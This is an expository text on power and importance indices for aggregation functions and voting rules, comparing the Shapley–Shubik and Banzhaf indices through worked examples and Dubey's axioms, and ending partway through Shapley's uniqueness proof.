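# Axioms for Measuring How Much Each Agent Matters in an Aggregation Function

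## Voting rules as functions, and the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices

An aggregation function is a rule that turns the inputs of several participants, called *agents*, into one output. The agents can be people, forecasts or machine parts. For example, a committee's voting rule turns a list of yes and no votes into a decision, and a grid operator may use a function to merge several weather forecasts into one. An engineer may use the maximum, taking the worst fault reading among a machine's parts as the state of the whole machine. Mathematicians usually also require that raising an input never lowers the output and that the function reaches every possible output value.

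An *importance index* is a formula that assigns each agent a number that measures how much that agent matters to the output. Writers on voting call this a *power index* and have proposed many. The two best known are the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices.

In *Importance in Systems with Interval Decisions*, Kurz (2018) gives practical reasons for measuring each agent's importance. A manufacturer can save money by dropping a component of no importance. A very important component is a natural target for attack, and a very important voter for bribery, so a designer may want to keep every agent's importance low. Both classical indices are still in use. The review *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes the Shapley–Shubik index as a key tool for working out who controls a company through networks of shareholdings. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) extends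 both indices to ensembles that choose an answer by plurality vote.

### Why weights mislead

Many aggregation functions give each agent a weight, but these weights don't reliably measure how much each agent matters. Kurz's example is the weighted median, which sorts the agents' inputs from smallest to largest, adds up the agents' weights in that order, and outputs the input at which the running total first passes half of the total weight.

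Take four agents with weights 5, 4, 3 and 1. The weights sum to 13, so the running total has to reach 7. The fourth agent's input could be the median only if the agents ahead of it had a total weight of exactly 6. No combination of 5, 4 and 3 adds up to 6, so the fourth agent never affects the output, despite its positive weight. Any two of the other three agents have a total weight of at least 7, so the output is the middle one of their three inputs, and the agent with weight 5 has no advantage over the agent with weight 3. If the importances must sum to 1, the only sensible answer is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

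The same thing happens in voting. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. The first member has more than three times the votes of the third, but all three are in identical positions because any two can pass a proposal and none can pass one alone.

### Yes–no rules as functions

Most of the theory starts from the case where each agent says yes or no and the output is also yes or no. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ agents. The set $S$ of agents who say yes describes a vote completely and is called a *coalition*, though its members need not have coordinated. A voting rule is a function $v$ with $v(S) = 1$ if $S$ wins and $v(S) = 0$ if it loses.

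The function $v$ is a *simple game* if the empty coalition loses, the full coalition $N$ wins, and extra supporters never turn a win into a loss. The word "game" comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who introduced the concept in their work on game theory. Shapley's *Simple Games* (1954) defined a simple game as one in which each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent".

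The *minimal winning coalitions* of a simple game are the winning coalitions that would lose if any single member left. Adding members never makes a winning coalition lose, so a coalition wins exactly when it contains a minimal winning coalition. Listing the minimal winning coalitions is therefore enough to specify the game. In Napel's council, they are the three pairs.

A *weighted game* $[q; w_1, \dots, w_n]$ is a simple game that can be described by weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a quota $q$, so that a coalition wins when its total weight is at least $q$. The same game has many descriptions. The games $[7; 5, 4, 3, 1]$, $[7; 4, 4, 4, 1]$ and $[2; 1, 1, 1, 0]$ all have the same winning coalitions, so they are the same function. An index of importance for the function should therefore give the same values for all three, which rules out using the weights themselves.

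Some voting rules have a weighted form even though they aren't stated in terms of weights. The UN Security Council requires nine yes votes out of fifteen, including those of all five permanent members. Napel notes that, ignoring abstentions, this is the weighted game with quota 39 in which each permanent member has weight 7 and each of the other ten has weight 1.

Other rules have no weighted form. Napel gives a six-agent example that can be pictured as three couples, A and B, C and D, E and F, where a coalition wins if it contains at least one whole couple. Suppose weights and a quota $q$ existed. The coalitions AB and CDEF both win, so the six weights total at least $2q$. But ACE and BDF, which together contain the same six agents, both lose, so the six weights total less than $2q$, a contradiction. Real examples of rules without a weighted form include the qualified majority rule in the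 Council of the European Union and the US legislative process, with its House, Senate, Vice-President and President. Because these rules have no weights, anyone who wants to measure each agent's importance needs an index.

A few more terms recur constantly:

- The *unanimity game* on a set $T$ is the simple game in which a coalition wins exactly when it contains all of $T$. Every simple game is a combination of unanimity games, one for each minimal winning coalition, joined by "or". The rule for the three couples is "all of AB, or all of CD, or all of EF".
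- An agent is *null* if adding that agent to a coalition never changes whether it wins, like the fourth agent in [7; 5, 4, 3, 1].
- Two agents are *interchangeable* if swapping one for the other in a coalition never changes whether it wins, like the other three agents in that game.

Finally, a *TU game* (short for "transferable utility") is a function that gives every coalition a real number, its worth, with 0 for the empty coalition. Worth usually represents money that a coalition can earn and its members can divide among themselves. Simple games are the TU games in which worth is always 0 or 1 and the other conditions above hold. The sum of two TU games is a TU game, but the sum of two simple games is not a simple game, because the full coalition has worth 2. This difference causes problems later.

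### Swings, pivots and the formulas

Both classical indices count the occasions on which an agent makes the difference. They differ in what counts as an occasion.

A *swing* for agent $i$ is a losing coalition $S$, not containing $i$, that becomes winning when $i$ joins. For such a coalition $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = 1$, and for every other coalition without $i$ the difference is 0. There are $2^{n-1}$ coalitions that do not contain $i$. The *absolute Banzhaf index* is the proportion of them that are swings:

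$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

Equivalently, it is the probability that agent $i$'s vote decides the outcome if all the other agents vote by tossing fair coins. These values do not usually add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum gives the *normalised Banzhaf index*, $\beta_i(v) / \sum_j \beta_j(v)$.

The Shapley–Shubik index counts orders of the agents instead of coalitions. In each order, the agents join a coalition one at a time until everyone is in. The agent whose arrival turns the coalition from losing to winning is the *pivot* of that order. An agent's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the share of the $n!$ possible orders in which that agent is the pivot.

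It is a special case of the *Shapley value*, which applies to every TU game:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of agents in $S$. The fraction is the probability that the agents who arrive before $i$ in a random order are exactly the members of $S$, since those members can arrive in any of $|S|!$ orders and the agents after $i$ in any of $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that $i$ adds to the worth of the agents who arrived earlier. In a simple game this amount is 1 when $i$ is the pivot and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley value equals the Shapley–Shubik index.

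To find the weighted median, we go through the inputs from smallest to largest until the running weight reaches 7. This is the same procedure as finding the pivot of [7; 5, 4, 3, 1]. If the agents' inputs are independent draws from one continuous distribution, all orders are equally likely, so an agent's Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that its input is the weighted median. Napel uses this to motivate the index for bodies that choose a policy from a continuous scale.

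### A worked example

In the game [3; 2, 1, 1], the quota is 3, agent 1 has weight 2, and agents 2 and 3 have weight 1 each. The minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, because a proposal passes only with the support of agent 1 and at least one other agent. The three agents can be ordered in six ways.

| Order of arrival | Running weight | Pivot |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | agent 2 |
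| 1, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 4 | agent 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4 | agent 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 4 | agent 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4 | agent 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 4 | agent 1 |

Agent 1 is the pivot in four of the six orders and the other two agents in one each, so the Shapley–Shubik index is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

To compute the Banzhaf index, we count each agent's swings among the four coalitions that leave it out. For agent 1, the coalitions {2}, {3} and {2, 3} are swings because they lose on their own and win when agent 1 joins. The empty coalition loses either way. For agent 2, only {1} is a swing, since the empty coalition and {3} lose with or without agent 2, and {1, 3} wins either way. Agent 3 is in the same position as agent 2, so it also has one swing. Dividing by four gives the absolute Banzhaf index, (3/4, 1/4, 1/4). These values sum to 5/4, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the normalised Banzhaf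 index, (3/5, 1/5, 1/5).

The two indices disagree only because they weight swings differently. With three agents, the fraction in the Shapley formula is 1/6 for a coalition of one agent and 1/3 for an empty coalition or a coalition of two. Agent 1 has swings for two coalitions of one agent and one coalition of two, so its total is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. The Banzhaf index gives these three swings equal weight. The Shapley–Shubik index gives extra weight to swings of very small and very large coalitions. With five agents, a swing of the empty coalition or of all four other agents counts 1/5, while a swing of a two-agent coalition counts only 1/30.

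Kurz describes the difference in another way. The agents vote yes or no one at a time, in random order. One of these votes settles the result, whatever the remaining agents say. An agent's Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that the agent casts that vote. This holds when the agents vote independently and each says yes with the same probability, whatever that probability is. The Banzhaf index uses only the orders in which the agent comes last, after all the others have voted.

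Anyone who looks up published values should check which scaling they are in, because the terminology is a mess. Kurz uses "absolute" for the bare number of swings. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) divides the number of swings by $2^n$ instead of $2^{n-1}$, which halves every value. And *The algebraic structures of social organizations* (2025) warns that some authors attach the word "normalized" to the version with $2^{n-1}$, the one that Napel and many others call absolute. For the example, the possibilities are:

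| Quantity for [3; 2, 1, 1] | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Number of swings | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Swings divided by $2^n$ | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| Absolute Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |

### Where the two indices came from

Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the Banzhaf index to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist who was thinking about how a world assembly of nations should allot votes. Penrose measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half when everyone else votes at random. This excess is always half the absolute Banzhaf index. In [3; 2, 1, 1], agent 1 loses in only one of the eight possible votes, when agent 1 says yes and the others say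 no. So agent 1's chance of success is 7/8, and the excess over one half is 3/8, which is half of agent 1's absolute Banzhaf index of 3/4. In 1952 Penrose doubled his measure, making it identical to the absolute Banzhaf index, but hardly anyone noticed his work until the late 1990s.

The Shapley–Shubik index came out of game theory. Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, sought to assign a value to the prospect of playing a game, so that the theory could handle games whose outcomes include playing further games. The paper deduces this value from three axioms, assuming that players cooperate and can transfer utility to one another. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, applied the value to simple games, with the US Congress as one example. They worried that the voting system in a constitution can contain a bias that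 its designers neither intended nor suspected.

John Banzhaf, a lawyer, developed his measure during the American litigation over "one person, one vote". His first paper, in 1965, counted the voting combinations in which a legislator can change the outcome. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, expressed this as a fraction of all combinations and calculated that a New Yorker had 3.312 times the voting power of a citizen elsewhere in the country in presidential elections. He counted every combination equally because nobody can say in advance which combinations will occur most often, or which will come up on the issues that matter most. The index measures the power that the rules themselves give each voter, which may be quite different from the voter's influence in actual elections. According to Felsenthal and Machover, it was Banzhaf's followers who began rescaling the values to sum to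 1.

### When the indices disagree

In [3; 2, 1, 1], agent 1 is four times as important as agent 2 according to the Shapley–Shubik index, but three times as important according to the Banzhaf index. Users can't simply correct for this difference, because neither index always gives large agents a higher value than the other index does. Kurz mentions the weighted median with weights 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 as a case where the importance of the agents is ambiguous. In the corresponding game, [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], the large agent is the pivot when it arrives second, third or fourth, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 3/5. It has 14 swings, against 2 for each small agent, so its normalised Banzhaf index is 14/22, or 7/11. The large agent's Banzhaf value is therefore higher than its Shapley–Shubik value here, whereas in [3; 2, 1, 1] it was lower.

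Napel reports that in every weighted game the two indices rank the agents in the same order, so they can differ only in the sizes of the gaps. Outside weighted games, the order can also differ. Napel gives an example with eight agents in which a coalition must win in two separate bodies. The first body consists of agents 1 to 4 and needs any two of them. The second consists of agents 5 to 8 and uses the rule [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], where agent 5 has weight 2 and the others have weight 1 each. The absolute Banzhaf index ranks agent 1 above agent 6 (12/64 to 11/64), but the Shapley–Shubik index ranks agent 6 above agent 1 (44/420 to 39/420).

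Each index correctly counts what it is defined to count, so more arithmetic cannot settle which one measures importance. One can instead compare the indices by their general properties. An *axiom* is a property that one might demand of any index, stated without reference to a particular formula, for example that a null agent should get 0. A *characterisation* is a proof that exactly one index satisfies a given list of axioms on a given class of functions.

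An axiomatic characterization depends on the class of games as much as on the list of axioms. In 1954 Shapley and Shubik claimed that any alternative to their index would conflict with either symmetry or additivity, citing Shapley's proof of the year before. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the claim is false. Shapley's proof relies on adding games together, which works for TU games, but the sum of two simple games is not a simple game, so the proof does not carry over to voting rules. Shapley had left open whether an axiomatic foundation was possible for simple games alone. Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, showed that it was, using efficiency, symmetry, the null property and a replacement for additivity now called the transfer axiom.

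Such a theorem lets people who disagree about the numbers debate the properties behind them. Anyone who accepts all four of Dubey's axioms for the purpose at hand must assign agent 1 a value of 2/3 in [3; 2, 1, 1], so someone who prefers 3/5 has to reject at least one axiom and can be asked which one and why.

A characterisation cannot show that its own axioms are the right ones. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, also derived the Banzhaf index from axioms, so the existence of a characterisation does not favour either index. Felsenthal and Machover accept Dubey's 1975 uniqueness proof as correct but consider its transfer axiom "by no means compelling" as a requirement on a measure of voting power.

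## Stating the four axioms and testing an index against them

An importance index $p$ assigns a number $p_i(v)$ to each agent $i$ in every simple game $v$. The Shapley–Shubik values $\varphi_i(v)$ and the absolute Banzhaf values $\beta_i(v)$ are two examples. Dubey's four axioms are conditions on $p$, and an index satisfies an axiom only if the condition holds in every simple game.

One game is enough to show that an index fails an axiom, but showing that it passes in general requires an argument from its formula. With three agents there are only 18 simple games, so anyone can check them all. With six agents there are 7,828,352, and even checking all of those wouldn't show that the index passes with seven.

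### Efficiency

An index satisfies *efficiency* if, for every simple game $v$,

$$\sum_{i \in N} p_i(v) = 1.$$

Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, describes this axiom as a normalisation requirement that the agents' values be shares that sum to one. As a claim about importance, it means that every voting rule contains the same total importance, and that rules differ only in how they divide it among the agents. In a TU game the total is $v(N)$ instead of 1, and the axiom has the more concrete meaning that the agents divide exactly what the full coalition earns.

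One test of an index is whether its values sum to 1. The Shapley–Shubik index passes because every order of the agents has exactly one pivot. As agents join one at a time, the coalition grows from the empty one, which loses, to the full one, which wins. Adding a supporter never turns a win into a loss, so the switch happens only once, and the agent who causes it is the pivot. Each agent's share is the fraction of the $n!$ orders in which it is the pivot, so the shares sum to 1.

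The absolute Banzhaf index fails because its values do not always sum to 1. In the worked example, [3; 2, 1, 1], they sum to 5/4. In the unanimity game on all three agents, each agent swings only the coalition of the other two, so each gets 1/4 and the total is 3/4. *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Haimanko, 2025) gives the values for simple majority among three agents as (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which sum to 3/2.

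The result of an efficiency test can depend on the games chosen. In a unanimity game on $t$ agents, each agent has an absolute Banzhaf index of $1/2^{t-1}$, so the total is $t/2^{t-1}$, which equals 1 when $t$ is 1 or 2. Someone who tried only dictatorships and two-agent unanimity would conclude that the index is efficient, but the total falls to about 0.02 by $t = 10$. For TU games, too, the Banzhaf value does not always distribute the whole worth of the full coalition, whereas the Shapley value does. Van der Laan and van den Brink (1998) single out this difference as important in *Axiomatizations of the normalized Banzhaf value and the Shapley value*.

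### Symmetry and anonymity

*Symmetry* is the requirement that interchangeable agents get equal values. Formally, if

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\}) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i, j\},$$

then $p_i(v) = p_j(v)$. The idea is that two agents who can replace each other in every coalition are equally important, whatever else distinguishes them.

The test for symmetry is to find interchangeable agents and compare their values. In a weighted game, agents with equal weights are always interchangeable, but agents with unequal weights may be too, like the first three in [7; 5, 4, 3, 1]. Measuring importance by each agent's share of the total weight violates symmetry in that game because it gives those three agents different values.

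Abe gives a less obvious example of an index that fails. The agents arrive in the order 1, 2, ..., $n$ and then in the reverse order, and the pivot of each order gets half a point. In [3; 2, 1, 1], agent 2 is the pivot of the order 1, 2, 3 and agent 1 is the pivot of the order 3, 2, 1, so the values are (1/2, 1/2, 0). Agents 2 and 3 are interchangeable, but agent 2 gets 1/2 and agent 3 gets nothing. The index is efficient and uses pivots, as the Shapley–Shubik index does, but it fails because it uses only two of the six orders.

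*Anonymity* is a stronger condition. Let $\pi$ be a relabelling of the agents, and let $\pi v$ be the game in which agent $\pi(i)$ has the role that agent $i$ has in $v$. An index is anonymous if

$$p_{\pi(i)}(\pi v) = p_i(v)$$

for every game $v$, every agent $i$ and every relabelling $\pi$. Symmetry compares two agents within one game. Anonymity compares agents who have the same role in different games, and requires that the value depend on the role alone.

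Anonymity implies symmetry. If $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable in $v$, swapping their labels leaves $v$ unchanged, so by anonymity, their values must be equal. The converse does not hold, so Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem (2019) call symmetry a relaxation of anonymity in *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions*.

An index that Abe constructs for a different purpose satisfies symmetry but violates anonymity. It equals the Shapley–Shubik index in every game except the one whose minimal winning coalitions are the pairs consisting of agent 1 and one other agent. In that game, every agent gets $1/n$. With three agents, the exceptional game is [3; 2, 1, 1], and its values are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Symmetry holds there because agents 2 and 3 get the same value. If agent 2 has the large weight instead, as in [3; 1, 2, 1], the game is not the exceptional one, so agent 2 gets its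 Shapley–Shubik index of 2/3. Anonymity fails because agent 1 gets 1/3 and agent 2 gets 2/3 for the same role.

Both classical indices are anonymous, because the factor in front of $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ in their formulas depends on how many agents are in $S$, not on who they are. Rescaling the Banzhaf values to sum to 1 preserves anonymity, because it divides every agent's value in a game by the same number.

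The names of these two conditions vary between authors. Einy and Haimanko, in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, use "symmetry" for anonymity and "equal treatment" for the weaker condition. Shapley's 1953 symmetry axiom was also the relabelling version. Einy and Haimanko note that equal treatment is enough for uniqueness in most characterisations that include efficiency, and that anonymity is necessary mainly when there are infinitely many agents.

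### The null property and the dummy axiom

An index satisfies the *null property* if $p_i(v) = 0$ whenever

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}.$$

Under the axiom, an agent's importance depends on its effect on the output, not on its seat or weight. The quickest way to find null agents is to list the minimal winning coalitions, because an agent is null exactly when it belongs to none of them.

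An index that gives every agent $1/n$ in every game satisfies efficiency and anonymity but fails the null-agent axiom. In [7; 5, 4, 3, 1], it assigns 1/4 to the fourth agent, who is null. The Shapley–Shubik and absolute Banzhaf indices pass because every difference in their formulas is 0 for a null agent. The normalised Banzhaf index also passes, since it divides that 0 by a positive number. The divisor is always positive because every simple game has at least one swing. If we add agents one by one to the empty coalition, some arrival must turn a loss into a win.

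The null property requires an index to give 0 to any agent who never affects the outcome, but it allows an index to give 0 to agents who do. Haimanko mentions the index $p_i(v) = v(\{i\})$, which is 1 if agent $i$ can win alone and 0 otherwise. This index gives null agents 0, but it also gives 0 to every agent in a simple majority vote among three, where each agent can affect the outcome.

The *dummy axiom* is stronger than the null property because it also fixes a value at the top of the scale. Agent $i$ is a *dummy* in $v$ if

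$$v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) + v(\{i\}) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\},$$

so that $i$ always adds to a coalition exactly what $i$ is worth alone. The axiom requires $p_i(v) = v(\{i\})$ for such an agent. In a simple game there are two ways to be a dummy. If $v(\{i\}) = 0$, agent $i$ is null. If $v(\{i\}) = 1$, then $v(S)$ must be 0 for every coalition without $i$, since no worth exceeds 1. Agent $i$ then wins alone and nobody can win without $i$, which makes $i$ a dictator.

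Haimanko reads the axiom as setting a scale, with 0 for an agent who never swings the outcome and 1 for an agent who always determines it. Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, uses a similar condition, arguing that it is hard to imagine a more powerful position than a dictator's. The word "dummy" can be confusing in the older literature, because Weber uses it for a null agent and uses "strategic dummy" for the wider notion that includes dictators.

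For an efficient index, the two axioms amount to the same thing. Every agent in a dictatorship except the dictator is null, so the null property gives the others 0 and efficiency leaves 1 for the dictator. The axioms can differ when an index is not efficient. For example, half the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies the null property but gives a dictator only 1/2.

The dummy axiom also distinguishes between scalings of the Banzhaf index. A dictator has a swing for each of the $2^{n-1}$ coalitions of other agents. The swing count therefore gives the dictator $2^{n-1}$, dividing it by $2^n$ gives 1/2, and dividing it by $2^{n-1}$ gives 1. All three scalings satisfy the null property, but with two or more agents, only the division by $2^{n-1}$, called the absolute Banzhaf index, satisfies the dummy axiom.

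### Shapley's carrier axiom

Shapley's 1953 paper used three axioms, not four, because one of them combined efficiency with the null property. A coalition $T$ is a *carrier* of $v$ if $v(S) = v(S \cap T)$ for every coalition $S$, which means that agents outside $T$ make no difference to any coalition's worth. The axiom requires

$$\sum_{i \in T} p_i(v) = v(T) \quad \text{for every carrier } T.$$

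Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* calls this condition "efficiency", but it is stronger than efficiency in the modern sense. The full coalition $N$ is always a carrier, which gives ordinary efficiency. If agent $i$ is null, then $N \setminus \{i\}$ is also a carrier, with the same worth as $N$. The values of all the agents then have the same sum as the values of everyone except $i$, so $i$ must get 0.

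Conversely, the null property and efficiency together imply the carrier axiom. Agents outside a carrier $T$ are null, so they get 0 by the null property. By efficiency, the values of the agents in $T$ then sum to $v(N)$, which equals $v(T)$. In [7; 5, 4, 3, 1], for instance, the first three agents form a carrier, so the carrier axiom requires their values to sum to 1.

Splitting the axiom in two lets someone accept one half and reject the other. Supporters of the absolute Banzhaf index have to do this, because the index satisfies the null property but is not efficient.

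### Why additivity needs a replacement

The third of Shapley's axioms, after the carrier axiom and symmetry, was *additivity*:

$$p_i(v + w) = p_i(v) + p_i(w)$$

for all TU games $v$ and $w$. For games about money this is a natural requirement. Suppose that several firms can cooperate on two unrelated contracts, and that $v(S)$ and $w(S)$ are the profits that the firms in $S$ could earn from each. Additivity means that a firm's value is the same whether the firms treat the contracts as two games or as one.

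For voting rules, the axiom places no constraint on an index, because an index of voting power is defined only for simple games and the sum of two simple games is never a simple game. Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem observe more generally that a linear combination of simple games is almost never a simple game.

If we restrict Shapley's axioms to simple games, additivity can't exclude any index because there is no pair of simple games to which it applies. The normalised Banzhaf index satisfies the other axioms too, since it is efficient and anonymous and has the null property. The Shapley–Shubik index also satisfies all the axioms. This agrees with the finding in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* that Shapley's axioms do not specify a unique value on monotone simple games.

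Dubey's paper also shows that Shapley's axioms do single out the Shapley value on the wider class of games that have worths 0 and 1 but need not be monotone, so the restriction to these worths does not cause the trouble. In that wider class, two games with no winning coalition in common add up to another game in the class. Two simple games in the sense used here always share the winning coalition $N$, so their sum gives $N$ a worth of 2 and is not a simple game.

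### The transfer axiom

Two other ways of combining voting rules always produce a voting rule. For simple games $u$ and $v$, define

$$(u \vee v)(S) = \max\{u(S), v(S)\}, \qquad (u \wedge v)(S) = \min\{u(S), v(S)\}.$$

A coalition wins in $u \vee v$ ("$u$ or $v$") if it wins under at least one of the two rules. It wins in $u \wedge v$ ("$u$ and $v$") if it wins under both, as when a bill has to pass two chambers. Both combinations are simple games. The empty coalition loses under both rules and the full coalition wins under both, so the same is true in each combination. Adding an agent to a coalition never lowers $u$ or $v$, so it never lowers their maximum, $u \vee v$, or their minimum, $u \wedge v$.

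The two combinations also preserve the sum. For any two numbers, $x + y = \max\{x, y\} + \min\{x, y\}$. Applying this to every coalition gives

$$u + v = (u \vee v) + (u \wedge v).$$

The sum $u + v$ is not a simple game, but all four games on the two sides of the equation are. Now take an index that is additive on TU games. Its values for $u$ and $v$ add up to its value for $u + v$. By the equation, this is also its value for $(u \vee v) + (u \wedge v)$, which by additivity equals the values for $u \vee v$ and $u \wedge v$ added together. The *transfer axiom* keeps the first and last steps of this chain and leaves out the middle, where the games aren't simple:

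$$p_i(u) + p_i(v) = p_i(u \vee v) + p_i(u \wedge v)$$

for all simple games $u$ and $v$ and every agent $i$.

Transfer follows from additivity but refers only to simple games, so it can replace additivity as a requirement on an index defined only for those games.

Weber calls the condition a "lattice-theoretic analogue of linearity" (a lattice here is a class of games that contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members) and explains it in terms of moving winning coalitions between games. Moving the coalitions that win only in $v$ to $u$ turns $u$ into $u \vee v$ and $v$ into $u \wedge v$. Under the axiom, this leaves each agent's total over the two games unchanged, so the total depends only on how many of the two games each coalition wins in.

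An index satisfies transfer if its formula is linear in $v$. The Shapley–Shubik index is linear because it multiplies each difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ by a constant that doesn't depend on $v$, and adds up the results. Since $u + v$ and $(u \vee v) + (u \wedge v)$ agree on every coalition, the two sides of the axiom are equal. *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels* (2020) uses the same identity to prove transfer for a version of the index with more than two levels of approval. The absolute Banzhaf index satisfies transfer for the same reason, with $1/2^{n-1}$ as the constant. The argument doesn't apply to the normalised Banzhaf index, because it divides by a total that changes from game to game.

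### Testing transfer with numbers

We still need a counterexample to show that the normalised Banzhaf index fails, because the proof could break down even if the index passed. The counterexample can't use games where every coalition that wins in $u$ also wins in $v$, because then $u \vee v$ is $v$ and $u \wedge v$ is $u$, so every index passes. It also needs at least three agents. Abe notes that with two agents, efficiency, symmetry and the null property already determine the Shapley–Shubik index, so the normalised Banzhaf index coincides with it.

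With three agents, let $u$ be the unanimity game on {1, 2} and $v$ the unanimity game on {1, 3}. Then $u \vee v$ is the game [3; 2, 1, 1]. A coalition wins in $u \wedge v$ only if it contains both pairs, so $u \wedge v$ is the unanimity game on all three agents. In Weber's terms, replacing $u$ with $u \vee v$ and $v$ with $u \wedge v$ moves the coalition {1, 3} from $v$ to $u$.

| Game | Shapley–Shubik | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf |
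|---|---|---|---|
| $u$: unanimity on {1, 2} | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| $v$: unanimity on {1, 3} | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| **Sum for $u$ and $v$** | (1, 1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1/2, 1/2) |
| $u \vee v$: [3; 2, 1, 1] | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) | (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) |
| $u \wedge v$: unanimity on {1, 2, 3} | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
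| **Sum for $u \vee v$ and $u \wedge v$** | (1, 1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1/2, 1/2) | (14/15, 8/15, 8/15) |

The Shapley–Shubik and absolute Banzhaf indices each give the same sums before and after the move. Under the normalised Banzhaf index, however, agent 1's total drops from 1 to 14/15, and the other two agents gain 1/30 each.

The discrepancy comes from normalising the absolute Banzhaf values. They sum to 1 in $u$ and in $v$, so normalising changes nothing in those games. In $u \vee v$ they sum to 5/4, and dividing by 5/4 lowers agent 1's value from 3/4 to 3/5, a loss of 3/20. In $u \wedge v$ they sum to 3/4, and dividing by 3/4 raises agent 1's value from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of 1/12. The net loss is 1/15, because agent 1 has most of its value in $u \vee v$, where normalising lowers the values.

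The failure is easier to see with a second pair of games, [3; 2, 1, 1] and the unanimity game on {2, 3}. Their maximum is simple majority among three agents, and their minimum is again unanimity on all three. All three agents are interchangeable in both the maximum and the minimum, so any symmetric index gives them equal totals across the two. An index that also satisfies transfer must therefore give them equal totals across the original pair. The Shapley–Shubik totals are 2/3 for every agent, and the absolute Banzhaf totals are 3/4 for every agent. The normalised Banzhaf totals are unequal, at (3/5, 7/10, 7/10).

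The absolute Banzhaf index fails only the efficiency axiom, but rescaling its values to restore efficiency makes the index fail transfer. The Shapley–Shubik index satisfies all four axioms, and by Dubey's theorem it is the only index on simple games that does.

| Index | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null property | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute Banzhaf | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
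| Normalised Banzhaf | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

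## Proving that only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies all four

We needed only the formula of the Shapley–Shubik index to show that it satisfies the four axioms. Showing that no other index does is harder, because we have to work out $p_i(v)$ for every agent $i$ in every game $v$ knowing only that the index $p$ satisfies the axioms.

Shapley proved a uniqueness result for TU games in 1953, and Dubey proved the corresponding result for simple games in 1975. Both proofs begin with unanimity games, where efficiency, symmetry and the null property determine the values. The fourth axiom, additivity in Shapley's proof and transfer in Dubey's, then extends these values to all other games.

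### Unanimity games leave no choice

Write $u_T$ for the unanimity game on $T$. For a real number $c$, the scaled game $c\,u_T$ gives worth $c$ to every coalition that contains all of $T$, and 0 to every other coalition. Three of the axioms determine its values:

- An agent outside $T$ never changes a coalition's worth, so it gets 0 by the null property.
- Two agents in $T$ are interchangeable, because a coalition that lacks either of them has worth 0. By symmetry, all members of $T$ get the same value.
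- By efficiency, the values sum to the worth of the full coalition, which is $c$.

So each member of $T$ gets an equal share of $c$:

$$p_i(c\,u_T) = \frac{c}{|T|} \text{ if } i \in T, \qquad p_i(c\,u_T) = 0 \text{ if } i \notin T.$$

This holds for negative $c$ too, which matters for Shapley's proof. When $c = 1$, the game is simple and the argument involves no other game, so it also works in Dubey's proof.

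### Shapley's proof for TU games

Shapley's theorem is that the Shapley value is the only index on TU games that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null property and additivity. The proof writes an arbitrary TU game as a sum of scaled unanimity games,

$$v = \sum_{T \neq \emptyset} c_T\, u_T,$$

and we can find the coefficients $c_T$ by starting from the smallest coalitions. For a single agent, $c_{\{i\}} = v(\{i\})$. For a larger coalition $T$, suppose we already have the coefficients of all its proper subsets. Only the unanimity games on subsets of $T$ give $T$ a worth of 1, so the coefficients of these subsets must add up to $v(T)$. This leaves

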